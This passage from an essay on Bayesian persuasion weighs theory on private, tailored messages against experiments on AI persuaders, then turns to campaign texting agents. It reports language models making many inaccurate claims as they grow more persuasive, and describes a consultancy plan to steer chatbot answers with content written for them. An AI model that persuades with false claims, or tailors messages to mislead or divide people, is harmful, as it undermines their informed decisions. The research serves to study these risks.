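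If the sender asks people their type, he can tell each of the first two types about the feature they care about and tell the third nothing. Everyone has a reason to answer honestly, and people act 2/3 of the time. With a public signal, they act at most 7/12 of the time, or about 58%. When both features are present, the sender can persuade the first two types together only by revealing both features, which loses the third. This case is closer to the ski resort than the two-buyer example is, because the resort's customers want different things, not just different amounts of proof.

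The theorem can also fail with more than two actions. In the supplement to the published paper, Kolotilin and colleagues (2017) show that a sender may then gain by offering a choice of reports. Suppose a customer can choose no subscription, a basic one or a premium one. One type of customer may accept a report that recommends the premium version slightly too often, because the same report helps her choose between the basic version and nothing. A public signal would give everyone that help, which could stop the sender from influencing other customers as planned. According to the 2015 draft, the equivalence also fails if the sender can combine information with payments, such as discounts.

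### Do rival senders bring out the truth?

The firms considered so far each disclose facts about their own product. In other models, several senders disclose evidence about the same question. Gentzkow and Kamenica note in slides on *Competition in persuasion* that media ownership rules, free speech law and adversarial courts all draw on a long-held view that competition among senders increases information.

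For example, the prosecutor's investigation led the judge to convict 60 of 100 defendants, though only 30 of those 60 were guilty. A defence lawyer who wants as few convictions as possible could order a further test on the 60. If it proves just one of them guilty, only 29 of the other 59 are guilty. The judge's estimate of the probability that each of the 59 is guilty then falls from 50% to 49%, and she acquits them all.

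The prosecutor would then want to change his own investigation. As long as some guilty and innocent defendants look the same to the judge, one side can gain by adding evidence, so only full disclosure is stable. If she convicts the defendants she can't tell apart, the defence can prove a few of them guilty and so lower the probability that the rest are guilty below her threshold for conviction. If she acquits them, the prosecutor can clear some of the innocent and so raise that probability for the rest to her threshold.

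This argument holds only if the senders are opposed and each can add any evidence they like. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) find that, in general, competition can increase or decrease the information revealed. They identify a condition on the signals available to each sender under which competing senders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences. Roughly, whatever the others disclose, each sender must be able to produce any more informative result. A rival who lacks access to the relevant data, or can run only certain tests, may not meet this condition.

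Competition also does little to protect consumers when rivals benefit from the same mistake. Two prosecutors who both want convictions would be content with the original investigation, and neither would add evidence that made conviction less likely. Similarly, two sellers may compete for a customer while both benefit from her belief that she needs the product.

Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, study senders who draw their signals independently. If the receiver has one best action in each state and the senders have enough messages available, there is an equilibrium that always reveals her best action. No sender can change this alone, because the others' messages already reveal that action. But this need not be the only equilibrium, and the researchers' computer searches found approximate, local equilibria that the senders preferred. The researchers cite earlier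 work showing that full revelation is the only equilibrium when the senders' interests are exactly opposed and they have enough messages. They also prove that finding a sender's best reply is NP-hard even with two senders, so real competitors may not reach these equilibria.

More rivals help when each sender discloses only the quality of his own proposal. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) shows that equally placed senders then reveal more as their number grows, but that each reveals everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

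In Hossain and colleagues' model, the receiver sees every sender's message, and in equilibrium each sender's disclosure rule is a best reply to the others'. Private messages make both assumptions harder to meet. A competitor may not be able to reach a particular shopper, and if it cannot find out what another firm shows her, it does not know which omission to correct.

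## What do private messages do to collective opinion?

"Collective opinion" can mean three things. The *average belief* is the average probability people give to the good state. The *count* is the number of people who vote yes or buy. *Disagreement* is how far apart people's beliefs are. A sender can change one of these without changing another.

### The average belief and the count

Over many cases, a sender's signals cannot raise the average belief of Bayesian receivers. Each receiver's posteriors average to her prior, so the mean posterior across receivers averages to their mean prior, however the sender correlates their messages.

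The count has no such anchor. In the large electorate described earlier, the prior is 0.3, every sincere voter has a threshold of 1/2, and the sender misleads barely half of the voters at a time:

| Proposals | Share of cases | Average belief | Yes votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 0.5 | everyone | passes |
| Bad, with a misleading campaign | about 60% | about 0.25 | just over half | passes |
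| Bad, without one | about 10% | 0 | nobody | fails |
| All | 100% | 0.3 | about 60% | about 90% pass |

If the sender said nothing, the average belief would also be 0.3, but nobody would vote yes and the proposal would fail. In two thirds of the sender's victories, the average belief is about 0.25, so voters on average think slightly worse of the proposal than they did before the campaign. This is possible because a vote depends only on whether the voter's belief reaches the threshold, not on how far below the threshold it is.

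In this electorate, private messages win the same number of votes on average as a public signal would, but waste fewer of them. When thresholds differ, as with the seller's two unlike buyers, private messages can also increase the number of people persuaded, though each buyer's beliefs still average 0.3.

*A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2022) shows that, in general, if everyone's belief must end at one of two values, Bayes' rule fixes the average share of people who hold the higher one in each state. The sender can choose how that share varies from case to case.

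The same rule limits how steady a division of opinion can be. Suppose nine people each start by assigning probability 1/2 to the good state, and each ends at 1/4 or 3/4. The number who end at 3/4 must average 6.75 in the good state and 2.25 in the bad one. That number can be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 9, but not any value from 1 to 8, because its average in the bad state would then be at least 2.5, the average of 1 through 4. A larger group with these beliefs could not split evenly every time either, because more of its members must end at 3/4, on average, in the good state than in the bad one.

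### What can two people believe at the same time?

Truthful signals never leave one person certain that a product is good and another certain that it is bad. A message can make someone certain that the product is bad only if the sender never sends that message when the product is good. Herings, Karos and Kerman (2023), in *Belief inducibility and informativeness*, prove that a combination of beliefs can occur if and only if there is some state that everyone still thinks possible. Their example is an operative who tries to stir up unrest in a foreign country by dividing its people. He can sometimes make one person certain of X and another almost certain of a conflicting claim, Y, but he can never make the first certain of X and the second certain of Y.

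How often people can hold opposed beliefs is a further question. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, study two people who start at 1/2 and end with one of two opposite beliefs, each equally often. Let those beliefs be 0.9 and 0.1. Each person's beliefs average 0.5, as they should, no matter how often the two people agree. Yet they must agree at least 80% of the time:

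1. A belief of 0.9 is right nine times out of ten, so when the state is good, the first person holds it in 90% of cases.
2. The second person does too.
3. Each of them misses at most 10% of the good cases, so both hold 0.9 in at least 80% of them.
4. By the same reasoning, both hold 0.1 in at least 80% of the bad cases.

If two people each hold a belief of either *r* or 1 − *r*, they must agree at least 2*r* − 1 of the time. Weaker beliefs allow more disagreement. With beliefs of 2/3 and 1/3, they need to agree only a third of the time.

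Matching each person's average belief to the prior is therefore necessary but not enough, because it checks people separately, while all their messages depend on the same state. In an example from Herings and colleagues, three people give state X a prior probability of 1/6. Half of the time, all three become certain that the state is not X. The rest of the time, one of them, each equally often, is certain that the state is not X, and the other two give X a probability of 1/2. Each person's beliefs average 1/6, but someone always correctly rules X out, so X could never happen, which contradicts its prior probability of 1/6.

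Arieli and colleagues credit Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera with a complete test of whether a joint distribution of two people's beliefs is possible. For any set of beliefs *A* for the first person and any set *B* for the second, the test compares the probability that the state is good and the first person's belief is in *A* with the probability that the state is good and the second person's belief is in *B*. The first probability can exceed the second by no more than the chance that the first person's belief is in *A* while the second's is outside *B*. The same must hold with the two people swapped. A joint distribution is possible if and only if it passes for every *A* and *B*.

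If *A* is 0.9 and *B* is 0.1 in the example, the two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05. Both people must therefore hold 0.9 in at least 40% of all cases, and both must hold 0.1 in at least another 40%.

Arieli and colleagues read this test as a numerical version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. According to the theorem, people with the same prior cannot hold different posteriors if those posteriors are *common knowledge*, meaning that each person knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows hers, and so on. Two people who always held opposite beliefs would violate the theorem, because each could infer the other's belief from her own.

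With three or more people, checking every pair is not enough to show that a set of beliefs is possible. The general test uses an imaginary trader who buys and sells an item worth 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, trading with each person at the price that person thinks is fair. Nobody expects to gain or lose, so the trader can't expect a profit either. If some trading plan would give the trader an expected profit, the beliefs are impossible. Arieli and colleagues prove that if no such plan exists, the beliefs are possible.

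Suppose three people's beliefs are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Any two of them could have such beliefs, but all three could not, because a trader who sold to everyone whose belief was above 2/3 and bought from everyone whose belief was below 1/3 would take in 2/3 on average, after paying for purchases, and would have to supply items worth at most 5/9 on average.

### How large can disagreement get?

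*Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) shows that the average gap between two people's beliefs is at most 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.42 when the prior *p* is 0.3. The sender reaches this limit by telling one person the truth and the other nothing, rather than by leading them to opposed convictions.

Wider gaps are possible but rarer. Suppose that 90 of 110 products are good. The seller says "yes" to both buyers about every good product, to only the first buyer about ten of the bad ones, and to only the second buyer about the other ten. Each buyer hears "yes" 100 times, 90 of them about good products, and so is right to be 90% confident that a product is good after hearing "yes". For each of the 20 bad products, one buyer is 90% confident that it is good while the other knows it is bad. The gap is therefore 0.9 in 18% of cases, and Burdzy and Pitman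 cite a long proof that no scheme produces a gap that large more often, whatever the prior.

A divisive sender's choice of scheme depends on how much extra he values the widest gaps. With a prior of 1/2, he can fully inform one person, which gives a gap of 1/2 every time, or use a scheme that gives a gap of 2/3 half of the time. Arieli and colleagues show that the first scheme is best if he values the gap or its square, but the second beats it if he values the cube.

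Arieli and Babichenko measure disagreement across a population by the variance of beliefs, which is zero under a public signal. With an even number of people, the average variance is greatest when half of them know the truth and the other half have heard nothing. It is then *p*(1 − *p*)/4, or 0.0525 for a prior *p* of 0.3. The vote-winning scheme in the table produces about 0.0375, roughly 70% of the maximum, although its sender has no interest in dividing people.

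### Messages that reveal nothing about what others heard

In the vote-winning scheme, a voter can learn about other voters, as well as the proposal, from her own message. If she hears "no", she knows that the proposal is bad and can work out that it still has about a 75% chance of passing.

*Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) studies signals that rule out such inferences because each person's message is informative about the state but independent of everyone else's. In an example with three people and two equally likely states, good and bad, the state matches the majority of the messages. When the state is good, the sender picks at random from the four combinations with at least two "good" messages. When it is bad, the sender picks at random from the four with at least two "bad" messages. Each message is right 75% of the time, but whichever message a person receives,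 the other two people are equally likely to have received any of the four possible pairs.

If the sender instead draws each person's message separately once the state is settled, someone who hears "good" expects the others to have heard it too, because all the messages depend on the same state.

If the three people vote as their messages suggest, the majority is always right, even though each person is right only 75% of the time. In the earlier three-voter scheme, each voter was right 70% of the time and the majority only 55%. A group's accuracy depends heavily on whether its members make mistakes on the same occasions, and measuring each member's accuracy separately would not reveal this.

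People learn less when their messages are private in this way. With two equally likely states, if one person's message is right with probability *r*, the best independent message for a second person reveals the truth with probability 2(1 − *r*) and otherwise reveals nothing. If the first message is right 90% of the time, the second person can learn the truth only 20% of the time. Kevin He and colleagues compare this to dividing a pie, except that with two states the slices add up to less than the whole.

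In a large group, each person learns little from their message. When the majority example is extended to larger groups, messages are right 64% of the time with nine people and 54% with 101. Arieli and colleagues prove that any fixed level of informativeness becomes impossible once the group is big enough.

A sender could not fully persuade a large electorate under this restriction. With a prior of 0.3, a fully persuaded voter hears "yes" on 60% of proposals, including every good one. If the messages were independent, three such voters would all hear "yes" on only 0.6³, or 21.6%, of proposals, but they must all hear it on the 30% that are good. The sender could therefore fully persuade at most two voters.

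When people cannot infer what their neighbours have heard, they also lose the ability to tell who is worth listening to. Herings and colleagues describe two people who start with a prior of 1/2. The second person learns the state half of the time, and the first never learns anything about it. In one version, the first person's message shows whether the second has learned the state. In the other, she gets the same message every time. Both versions produce identical beliefs about the state, but only the first lets her know when the other person is worth listening to. Herings and colleagues suggest that someone who knew this might not start an argument, so an operative who wants quarrels would choose the second version.

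### Elites that choose how divided the public is

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, asks what elites would do with public opinion as AI makes persuasion cheaper. The model is not one of Bayesian signals. An elite pays to shift support for a policy to whatever level it likes, and the citizens do no reasoning about why they hear what they hear. The cost can stand for information, schooling, rewards or propaganda, true or false. The model rests on these assumptions:

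- In each period there are two possible policies, and chance decides which one the elite wants.
- The elite needs a majority, and at exactly 50% it can choose either policy.
- Shifting opinion costs more the further it moves, and each extra step costs more than the last.
- Opinion stays where the elite leaves it until someone pays to move it again.

Polarisation here means closeness to an even split. It depends only on how many people are on each side, so it can be at its maximum even when the two sides barely differ in their beliefs.

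Kunievsky proves that whenever a single elite moves opinion, it moves it towards 50%. The elite may want the opposite policy later, and a narrow majority costs less to reverse. Suppose getting its policy is worth 1 to the elite, and shifting a share *x* of the public costs 10*x*². Support for the policy it wants now is 70%, and next period, the last, it is equally likely to want either policy. If it does nothing now, its expected cost over the two periods is 0.2. If it lowers support to about 63% now, the policy it wants still has a majority, and the expected cost falls to about 0.13.

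Elites shift public opinion further when persuasion costs less. If the cost were 20*x*², an elite in its last period would accept defeat when 80% of the public opposed its policy, because reducing opposition to 50% would cost 1.8. At 10*x*², the same shift would cost 0.9, and the elite would make it.

A rival can reverse the direction in which an elite moves opinion. Suppose a second elite, which always wants the opposite policy, takes over in the next period. It could easily win a majority from an evenly split public. Starting again from 70%, the first elite therefore does best to raise support to about 82%, where the rival's cost of overturning the majority would equal the value it places on its own policy. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". The lock is only partial because the first elite may itself want the other policy by then.

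This protection weakens as persuasion costs less. If the cost falls to 5*x*², the first elite has to push support to 95% to deter its rival. Below 4*x*², even unanimous support would not deter it. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, rival elites may keep the public cohesive when persuasion is expensive, but when it costs little, neither can deter the other and opinion converges on an even split. The results for a single elite are theorems, but these long-run results depend on the costs and other values that Kunievsky chose.

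### Reasons to expect less polarisation

The elite's incentive to push opinion towards an even split depends on uncertainty about which policy it will want later. If it will very likely want the same policy tomorrow as today, it has little reason to spend money on keeping opinion divided. Better forecasting, which AI might also provide, would then counteract the effect of cheaper persuasion. But when the elite temporarily wants the less likely policy, it moves opinion closer to 50% to prepare for the return of its usual preference.

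Kunievsky also leaves out the harm division does to a society, such as political violence and the loss of the ability to solve shared problems. An elite that suffered some of that harm might not push opinion nearly as close to an even split. In the model, only the elite in power can persuade, so nobody counters its messages until the next period.

Support would be harder to hold at 50% if citizens reasoned as Bayesians. In the electorate with a prior of 0.3, the average share of voters who support bad proposals can be at most 3/7 of the share who support good ones. If an elite limited to truthful signals kept support for good proposals at 50%, it could get no more than about 21% support for bad ones.

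When two sides compete by presenting evidence openly, as the prosecutor and the defence lawyer do, they can remove disagreement altogether because everyone learns the truth.

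## How much does tailoring add when AI tries to persuade real people?

Experiments with real people are narrower in scope than the theory. Researchers choose a position for an AI system to argue, then compare how much people's views shift when the system has information about them and when it has none. The systems have been persuasive, but the personal information has usually added little.

### The largest test

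In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for a fixed position. The conversations covered 707 issues in total and lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these people's final ratings and those of a control group.

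They tried three ways of using personal data. The first put the person's initial rating, and her own explanation of it, into the model's instructions. The second trained the model on conversations labelled with such answers and with facts such as age, ideology and party. The third used the same data to train a *reward model*, a second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies. Together, these methods added an average of 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and none added more than 1 point in any experiment. Other changes did much more:

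| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

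An average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, and personal data added about a twentieth of that. The model's instructions made a larger difference. Models told to rely on facts moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) reports 76,977 participants in both its preprint and published versions. That figure is the sum of the totals for three separate experiments, so anyone who joined two of them would be counted twice. It is safer to read it as the number of responses than as the number of different people.

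The 0.43 points also leave out some of what a model gains by adapting to a person, because a model without personal data still reads what she types and can answer her objections. The experiment therefore measured what the data added to a conversation that was already partly tailored. This adaptation may explain some of the 2.94-point advantage of conversation over a fixed message, though a conversation also gives the model room for more arguments.

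An earlier paper, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, suggested that personal data might help more in a dialogue than in a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues' result indicates that any such advantage is small, at least with the kinds of data they used.

### Where the 81% figure comes from

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger number. In the study, 900 participants held short debates with either a human or GPT-4, on topics on which people held weak, moderate or strong opinions. Some opponents received sociodemographic data about the participant. When GPT-4 had the data, the odds that participants agreed with it more after the debate were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who did not have the data.

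*Odds* are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Raising even odds by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, or a probability of 64.4%. This matches the paper's other headline figure, that GPT-4 with data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive.

Both figures use a human opponent as the baseline, so the 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of tailoring. In the preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 without the data used for tailoring had 21.3% higher odds than a human, but the difference was not statistically significant.

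Only a comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of tailoring. The published article originally reported a significant difference, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error that had produced this result. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised the odds by 48.7% (confidence interval −2.9% to 127.6%). Converted in the same way as before, GPT-4 with data would beat GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time (range 49% to 69%). The experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from no benefit.

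*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders and found no overall difference, though results varied widely between studies. Only one of the 12 comparisons, from Salvi and colleagues' experiment, involved tailoring, so pooling studies does not yet show how much tailoring adds.

### Tailored words or tailored facts?

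Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared a tailored message directly with a generic one. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on teachers' political views in the classroom, with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs
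- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it encouraged the person to find her own reasons to change her mind

Most of these moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message did about as well as the generic one, and the interview was often the weakest. The researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they would probably have missed a gain as small as 0.43 points. Their result is therefore compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues'.

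Argyle and colleagues also found that the tailored and generic messages differed in presentation, but one-sentence summaries of their arguments were very similar. The researchers wanted similar arguments so that better arguments could not explain any difference in persuasion. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender tailors messages by choosing which facts each person learns, whereas this experiment mostly held the arguments fixed and varied how GPT-4 presented them.

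Some researchers have had more success tailoring messages to psychological traits. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote marketing, political and health messages to suit people's personalities, moral values or political leanings, and the messages influenced attitudes and intentions. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, cite this work as evidence that tailored messages outperform untailored ones.

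Meguellati and colleagues ran two experiments comparing AI with human writers. When both wrote advertisements for people high in openness or neuroticism, participants preferred the AI's version 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. When both used general appeals, such as expert authority or popularity, participants preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. This suggests that AI has an advantage in writing advertisements for a general audience, but neither experiment shows how much tailoring adds, because neither compared tailored advertisements with general ones.

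### Donations and mistaken tailoring

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured donations. GPT-4.5 and human writers produced short social media posts for six cancer research charities. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different reader. Each participant saw six posts and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

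In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, a tailored post received an average of 13.7% of a 10-cent bonus and a generic one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, but the second had new human writers, who wrote tailored posts for people like themselves. All six posts competed for the same bonus, so the result shows that tailored posts attracted a larger share of the money, but not that tailoring every post would increase total donations.

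In the second experiment, readers found GPT-4.5's posts less persuasive when they were tailored to the wrong person. On a seven-point scale, they rated the wrongly tailored posts 4.55 on average, compared with 4.93 for correctly tailored posts and 4.94 for generic ones. A sender with unreliable data could therefore lose more from wrong matches than it gains from correct ones.

The evidence on tailoring was still mixed in late 2026. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports an advantage for replies that fit their context, while *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that large studies have found little benefit over strong generic instructions. Results may vary partly because of the kind of data used. Argyle and colleagues suggest that some hard-to-obtain fact about a person might help more than the usual demographic and political ones. In the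 theory, the most useful fact is the person's threshold, which age or party may predict poorly.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Most of these experiments measured opinions, while the theory is about actions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both, using 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked people to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

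In the first experiment, which compared 15 versions of the AI, a version's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on petition signing (the correlation was 0.05). In the second, telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did.

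This fits poorly with Bayesian persuasion, in which information changes beliefs, which then change actions. A supporter may need more confidence to sign a petition than to agree with it, so information could still matter. But if information were the main route to action, the information strategy should not have come last, behind strategies that asked people to plan how they would act or led them from small commitments to larger ones.

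These experiments did not vary personal data, so a small effect of tailoring on opinions is weak evidence about whether tailoring would change what people do.

### Newer models

Studies of newer models show that AI has become more persuasive, but they do not isolate the effect of tailoring either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. On immigration, four models released by August 2025 raised the share of people who took the assigned side by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier study of an older model found no clear difference between AI and campaign advertising.

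In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited an AI to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Its usual advantage seems to come from how much it can say, which doesn't depend on knowing anything about the reader.

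The effects of these conversations fade over time. In the 707-issue experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A campaign could still benefit if people were willing to talk to its AI shortly before election day, though voters, unlike the participants in these studies, would not be paid to do so.

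By comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this research, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. An extra 0.43 points could matter in a close election if the effect lasted until voting day and changed votes as well as survey answers, but neither is certain. The 0.43-point estimate also comes from models no newer than May 2025. More capable models might use personal data better, but they might also write better generic messages.

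### Does persuasion depend on false claims?

The sender in the theory never says anything false, but the AI systems in these experiments often made false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the 707-issue experiments, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

Models usually became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. The share that were accurate was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The pattern has exceptions, though:

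| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open-weight models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to fabricate information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last two rows suggest that false claims are a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. One model made more things up without becoming more convincing, while others became more accurate without becoming less convincing. Across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims probably appear because a model told to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones.

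False claims seem to persuade as well as true ones. In the contest with human experts, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied.

More facts do not always make AI more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction to rely on information raised the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0.

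### What would remain if the AI could say only true things?

From the 707-issue experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues calculate that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. Each extra claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion, so deleting the six or seven false claims would reduce the effect by about 2 points. Replacing them with true ones might not reduce it at all. The 2-point estimate is only a rough guide to scale because it treats a correlation as a cause.

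The donation experiments come closer to a direct test, because the researchers told both GPT-4.5 and the human writers to avoid false claims. GPT-4.5's posts still raised an average of 14.2% of the bonus in the first experiment, against 12.7% for the human posts, and 13.3% against 10.5% in the second. But every writer received this instruction, so the experiments do not show how much more the posts might have raised without it. The posts were also limited to 280 characters, which left little room for factual claims, true or false.

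A rule against false claims might restrict arguments for some candidates more than others. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a related study by Lin and colleagues found that models made more false statements when arguing for right-wing candidates than for left-wing ones.

Accuracy scores also miss the kind of persuasion the theory describes. Titova's challenger, who tells left and right voters different true things about his policy, would score 100%. To detect him, fact-checkers would have to compare what each group heard and ask what each message left out.

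### What average opinion cannot show

In the political experiments, researchers assigned the AI a position and averaged the change in opinion over unconnected people. That average can miss all three of the theory's sources of gain from private messages: giving people with different thresholds different amounts of evidence, showing opposed groups different facts, and choosing which people are misled on the same occasion.

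In the large electorate described earlier, the sender wins far more often with private messages than with a public signal, even though the average belief is the same in both cases. An experiment that measured only the average belief would find no difference, so the small effect of tailoring in real experiments is not evidence for or against the theory.

In the contest with human experts, 48% of people who initially opposed the assigned position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. This result is closer to the theory's measure of persuasion because it counts people who switched from opposing to supporting the position, much as a vote would. However, it concerns separate individuals, and the researchers did not compare tailored with generic conversations.

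The experiments raise doubt about whether real people behave like the theory's receivers. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, models moved supporters of a policy towards opposing it and opponents towards supporting it. In the 707-issue experiments, people moved on average towards the positions that researchers had assigned to the AI, which came from both sides of politics. Rational people who knew that the AI would argue its assigned side regardless of the truth would not, over many issues, move towards that side on average. The participants may not have known that the AI would do this, or may not have allowed for it.

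People can become more sceptical when someone points out a sender's motives. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first heard that it was politically biased. Without such a warning, people may trust an AI more than the theory allows, in which case the theory's upper limits on persuasion would not apply.

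### An experiment that could test private messages

None of the experiments above compares public with private messages to a group that makes a decision together. The three-voter example from earlier would make a simple test:

1. Participants vote in groups of three on proposals, knowing that 30% are good. Each earns a payment for voting correctly, which sets her threshold at 1/2.
2. A computer recommends how to vote, using a rule that the researchers explain to everyone.
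3. Some groups see one public recommendation. Others get private recommendations, either coordinated or drawn independently.
4. The researchers record each person's vote, her estimate of the chance that the proposal is good, and the group's decision.

If participants behave like the theory's sincere voters, proposals should pass 60% of the time with public messages, 75% with coordinated private ones and 58% with independent private ones. If each group voted once, the researchers would need about 150 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 75%. They would need more if some participants ignored the recommendations.

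Two variations of the experiment would test the assumptions about voters. The first would pay participants based on the group's decision instead of their own vote. This would give them a reason to think about when their vote is pivotal, and the coordinated scheme should then stop working. The second would recommend 60% of the bad proposals, instead of the 3/7 that rational voters will tolerate, to test whether participants take the recommendation rule into account. With a public message, rational voters would reject every proposal, while voters who simply trusted the recommendation would pass 72% of them.

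A second stage could replace the computer's recommendations with an AI that may use only facts from a checked list. The researchers would pay some members of each group to want one outcome and others to want another, as with Titova's left and right voters. In the first set of groups, everyone would read the same facts in the same words. In the second, everyone would read the same facts, but in words that suit each person, which is close to what Argyle and colleagues tested. In the third, the AI would also choose which facts each person saw. The researchers would then compare how often groups in the second and third sets made the decision the AI was promoting. The difference would show how much an AI gains from private disclosure itself.

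## Does the model describe how AI systems message people today?

The theory of private persuasion makes seven assumptions. The sender has a goal, knows each receiver's threshold and messages each receiver privately. The sender also commits to a signal rule that receivers know, coordinates messages across receivers and says nothing false. Receivers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. How many of these assumptions hold for a real AI system depends largely on who runs it and what they want from it.

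### Who is the sender?

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used language models to text with voters. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person almost always writes the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. One supplier, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 was about halfway to its target of 100. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI agents that campaigns load with approved material. The agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. The campaign is the sender, and like the prosecutor who wants convictions, it wants votes whatever the truth about its candidate.

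Commercial systems are harder to classify. A shop's own sales assistant has one sender, the shop. An assistant that carries advertising may have two, because the advertiser wants a sale while the platform also wants the user to come back. If an assistant buys things for its user, the sellers are the senders and the assistant is the receiver.

A general chatbot whose maker takes no side has no sender in the theory's sense, but outsiders can try to influence its answers. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes a plan that the consultancy Visigent wrote for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts. The plan was to publish hundreds of policy pages designed for chatbots and to buy space on websites that chatbots often cite. The firm would then track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the content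 until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. The campaign did not comment, and it may never have adopted the plan. Such a plan could reach many people, since about 25% of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote.

| Assumption | Campaign texting agent | Sales or advertising assistant | General chatbot with no side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender with a goal | Yes, the campaign | Yes, sometimes more than one | Only outsiders who try to steer it |
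| Known thresholds | Learns concerns, not thresholds | May learn tastes and budget | Outsiders do not know who is asking |
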